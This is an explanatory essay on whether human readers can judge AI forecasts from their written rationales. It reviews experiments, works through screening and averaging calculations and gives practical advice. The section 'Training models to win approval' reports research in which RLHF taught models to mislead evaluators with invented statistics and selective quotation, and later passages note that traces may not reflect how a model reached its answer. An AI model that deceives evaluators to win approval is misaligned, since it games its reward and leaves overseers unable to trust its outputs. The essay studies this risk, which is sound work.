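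Readers judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful than when they found it helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Experience with AI may also make people harder to mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could change their first answer after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled 73.3% of those with no experience of AI and 36.9% of those with some. But the experienced users accepted a correct suggestion only 51.1% of the time when their first answer was wrong.

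### Forecasting with a good or a flawed assistant

A reader could in principle work out the answer to an exam question, but nobody can work out a forecast's outcome in advance. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on real forecasts. Its 991 participants answered six numerical questions in November 2023 about the end of that year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. They could discuss the questions with an AI assistant as they worked.

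One group's assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly, the superforecasting assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions. Its forecast for sea arrivals was 20% too high, while the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high.

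Even so, both assistants seemed to help. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the flawed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, had a large effect on this result. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers decided to remove the question after seeing the data, so this is only weak evidence that better advice helped more.

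The results for individual questions don't consistently show that people ignored the flawed assistant's mistakes and kept its useful facts. On sea arrivals, people with the flawed assistant were barely more accurate than the control group, while those with the good assistant made about half the error. On the number of commercial flights, people with the flawed assistant were the most accurate, even though its own forecast was 46% too high. Many participants probably had no idea how many planes fly on a given day, so even a poor estimate could have given them a sensible order of magnitude. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, and the good and flawed assistants differed from the control assistant both in the model used and in whether they would give forecasts. So forecasts can improve after AI advice even if people can't tell good advice from bad.

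### Training models to win approval

Training may make a model's reasoning harder to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they are well argued, this training rewards the model for producing similar ones.

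Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People checked the outputs before and after training, with three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted outputs that were wrong:

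| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted itself less often. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The evaluators could consult the passage, but three minutes was too little time to check everything against it.

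When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding approval, not from training in general. Once forecasting questions resolve, a developer could train a model on its Brier scores, which would reward better probabilities without depending on anyone's approval. But the Brier score doesn't measure the rationale, so a model trained this way could still write misleading rationales, especially if other parts of its training reward pleasing text.

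The experiment used 2024 methods on models much smaller than today's best, and its readers had limited time. It shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current forecasting models.

### From human rationales to AI rationales

The tournament correlations between ratings and accuracy come from human-written rationales, and there is reason to expect weaker correlations for AI rationales. A person has to work to write a long, factual rationale, so length is some evidence of the effort behind the forecast. A language model can produce several hundred words with figures and sources in seconds, whatever the quality of its forecast. In Prophet Arena, asking models for fuller reasoning had almost no effect on their accuracy.

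If nearly every rationale is long and factual, readers' ratings will differ less, and a smaller spread of ratings weakens their correlation with accuracy. Suppose the spread shrinks to a fraction u of its former size and the underlying relation between ratings and accuracy stays the same. Then:

new correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If readers' ratings varied half as much for AI rationales as they did in Team Dynamics, the correlation of 0.19 for single forecasts would fall to about 0.10, and the correlation of 0.33 for forecasters to 0.17. The actual drop could be larger or smaller, because nobody knows how much less the ratings would vary.

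Readers may also pay attention to the wrong features of an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The researchers tested how well each of 57 features of the explanations, on its own, predicted whether the agent was right and whether the players chose its answer.

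Signs that the agent had understood the question predicted right answers with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning predicted them with 72%. The players' choices were easier to predict from surface features such as quotations (70%) and overlapping words (63%). Only one feature, whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence, was among the best predictors of both right answers and players' choices. The gap between the two may be overstated, because a language model scored the explanations for understanding and coherence and may have recognised some of the right answers.

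A rationale may also have little to do with how the model reached its number. People also write justifications after the fact, but a model can do so for any answer on request. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants said 56.5% of the time that R1's own trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said this 83.0% of the time about the one-sided arguments, even though a different model, which had played no part in finding the answer, had written those. The trace is not a reliable record either. The researchers cite earlier work in which models did not always follow their stated reasoning and a correct trace was only loosely related to a correct answer.

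Other differences make an AI's forecasts easier to assess than a person's. A model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier attempts. If every attempt has the same expected squared error, the errors average out to zero in the long run, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n attempts gives:

expected squared error of the average = expected squared error of one attempt × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

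With ρ = 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the expected squared error by 36%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 40%. Averaging removes random variation but not mistakes the model makes every time. Readers can also compare repeated attempts to see how stable the reasoning is. If a model forecasts 30% in every attempt but gives incompatible reasons, none of those reasons is likely to explain the number.

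Asking different models is usually more informative because their errors overlap less. The quiz players treated agreement between agents as a sign of reliability. When both agents gave the right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the agents disagreed and at least one was right. Relying on agreement usually helped, but when the agents agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of teams with a correct answer abandoned it.

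Readers can also check a model's sources, since a model can link to one for every claim. Checking can reveal an invented statistic, but not whether the model gave a true one the right weight. People may also become overconfident after looking at evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judging whether claims were true had an average confidence above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale even when they were wrong. Those who saw retrieved passages were more confident than those who saw only a model's explanation, whether or not they were right.

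The most important advantage is that a model can build a track record quickly. Telling skill from luck can take hundreds of questions. A person may need several seasons to answer that many, while a model can do so in a day. But the questions still take time to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Testing the model on questions that have already resolved is faster, but its training data may include the outcomes.

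People can also learn from a record less formally. The quiz players knew nothing about the agents at first, but before each round they chose which ones to work with. By the end, their preferences had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the agents' performance in the in-person tournament and 0.57 in the online one, though each figure covers only eight agents. When the agents disagreed, the players' success rate at picking the right answer also rose from 27% to 75%. The topics changed from round to round, so some of this improvement may not have come from learning.

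Readers can probably learn less from a single rationale by a model than from one by a human forecaster, but more from a model's record of results than from a human's. This is an inference from the differences above, since none of these experiments compared human and AI rationales directly.

### What screening by reading can achieve

Suppose an AI produces 100 forecasts, of which 70 are sound, meaning they fit the evidence available at the time. A reader reads the rationales and accepts 90% of the sound forecasts and 80% of the unsound ones. The reader has then accepted 63 sound forecasts and 24 unsound ones, so 72% of the accepted forecasts are sound, compared with 70% of the original set. If a more careful reader accepts just as many sound forecasts but only 60% of the unsound ones, the share rises to 78%.

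| | Forecasts passed | Sound among those passed | Forecasts rejected | Unsound among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader passes 80% of unsound forecasts | 87 | 72% | 13 | 46% |
| Reader passes 60% of unsound forecasts | 81 | 78% | 19 | 63% |

The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds that a passed forecast is sound = odds before reading × (share of sound forecasts passed / share of unsound forecasts passed)

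In this example, the odds that a forecast is sound are 70 to 30 before reading. The ratio of the two pass rates is 1.125 for the first reader and 1.5 for the second. A reader who passed everything would have a ratio of 1 and learn nothing. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.39. As a result, 58% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 50% of all answers. If a reader in this example had the same ratio, 76% of the forecasts they passed would be sound, compared with 70% of all forecasts.

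Rejections carry more information than approvals when a reader approves most forecasts. Overall, 30% of the forecasts are unsound, compared with 46% of those the first reader rejects and 63% of those the second rejects. But each reader also rejects seven sound forecasts, which make up most of the first reader's rejections.

The two rows could also describe one reader before and after a developer trains the model to win approval. If unsound rationales become more convincing and sound ones stay the same, the reader passes 87 forecasts instead of 81. The model appears to have improved, but the share of passed forecasts that are sound has fallen from 78% to 72%.

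### Using AI rationales in practice

Someone choosing between AI forecasters should first compare their records on similar questions. But past accuracy helps little in judging a single forecast, as Karvetski and colleagues found for people. A model's record on a given kind of question is the same for its best and worst forecasts.

Reading a rationale can help someone judge a single forecast if they look for definite faults. A rationale may have the wrong deadline, rely on an article that doesn't support its claim, or explain why an event is very unlikely and then give it a 40% chance. Any of these is a good reason to reject the forecast or ask the model to try again. Finding no such faults is much weaker evidence that the forecast is accurate.

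When two forecasts both survive this check, averaging them is usually better than choosing the one with the more impressive rationale. Suppose one says 20% and the other 40%:

| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 20% forecast | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Brier score of the 40% forecast | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Expected score when choosing at random | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score of the average, 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

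The average of the two forecasts beats a random choice between them by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. To do better than the average, a reader would have to pick the more accurate forecast more than 58% of the time if the event doesn't happen, or more than 54% of the time if it does. A reader who chose by the ACE ratings would be right about 52% of the time, which is not enough in either case. One who chose by the Team Dynamics ratings would be right about 56% of the time, which is enough only if the event happens.

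People who want to judge a model's general quality by its reasoning should read its rationales on many different questions and average ratings from several readers. Repeated answers to one question can't replace this variety, because luck in how that question resolves affects them all in the same way.

Readers should also record their ratings, along with the model's probability and version, before the outcome is known, to prevent outcome bias. Once enough questions have resolved, an organisation can check whether its readers' ratings predict accuracy, and stop relying on them if they don't.

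Two other precautions seem sensible but may not be enough. One is to ask the model for the strongest case against its forecast. This may make readers less likely to accept a bad forecast, but the evidence is the uncertain drop in wrong acceptances from 54% to 47%. The other is for readers to make their own forecast before they see the AI's. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment had to do this, and showing them the AI's reasoning still made them too willing to follow the AI.

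### Other reasons to ask for a rationale

People often want a rationale for reasons other than predicting accuracy. A rationale can show that a forecaster has the wrong facts or has misread the question. Suppose an AI had given the six-party talks a 60% chance of resuming because North Korean and Chinese officials were about to meet. The question required all six governments to meet together, so a reader could see at once that the AI had forecast a different event. From the probability alone, the reader could have learned only that the AI disagreed with other forecasters.

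Rationales also help people combine forecasts. Suppose three advisers each put the chance that a fugitive is in a certain building at 70%, and that without evidence the chance would be 50%. If they all rely on the same informant, the best combined forecast is still 70%. If each has separate evidence, and their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the odds multiply:

(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93%

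The three numbers are the same in both cases, so we can tell which calculation is right only from the reasons. Similarly, several AI forecasts that cite the same news report should get less weight than forecasts based on separate evidence.

A decision-maker may also need to know what a forecast depends on. A government official who hears that a ceasefire has a 30% chance can't tell from the number whether to press for a prisoner exchange or wait for an election, but could act on a rationale that identifies the main obstacle. If the rationale includes a simple model, other people can replace a doubtful assumption and see how much the forecast changes. When two forecasters disagree, their reasons can show whether they differ about a fact that someone could look up or about how much a fact they both accept matters.

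These are good reasons to keep asking for rationales, but they don't make a persuasive rationale better evidence for its forecast. Readers also may not reward the qualities that make a rationale useful for these purposes. In ACE, readers' ratings of a tip had almost no relation to whether it improved their forecasts. For a rationale to expose a misread question, the forecaster only has to state how they understood it, which may take one plain sentence.

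Most people who check the chance of rain never ask for the meteorologist's reasons, because weather forecasts have a long track record. An AI forecaster with a comparable record could be useful for many routine decisions without a written rationale. When a new kind of question has no such record, people need the reasons more, but they also have less evidence about how far to trust them.
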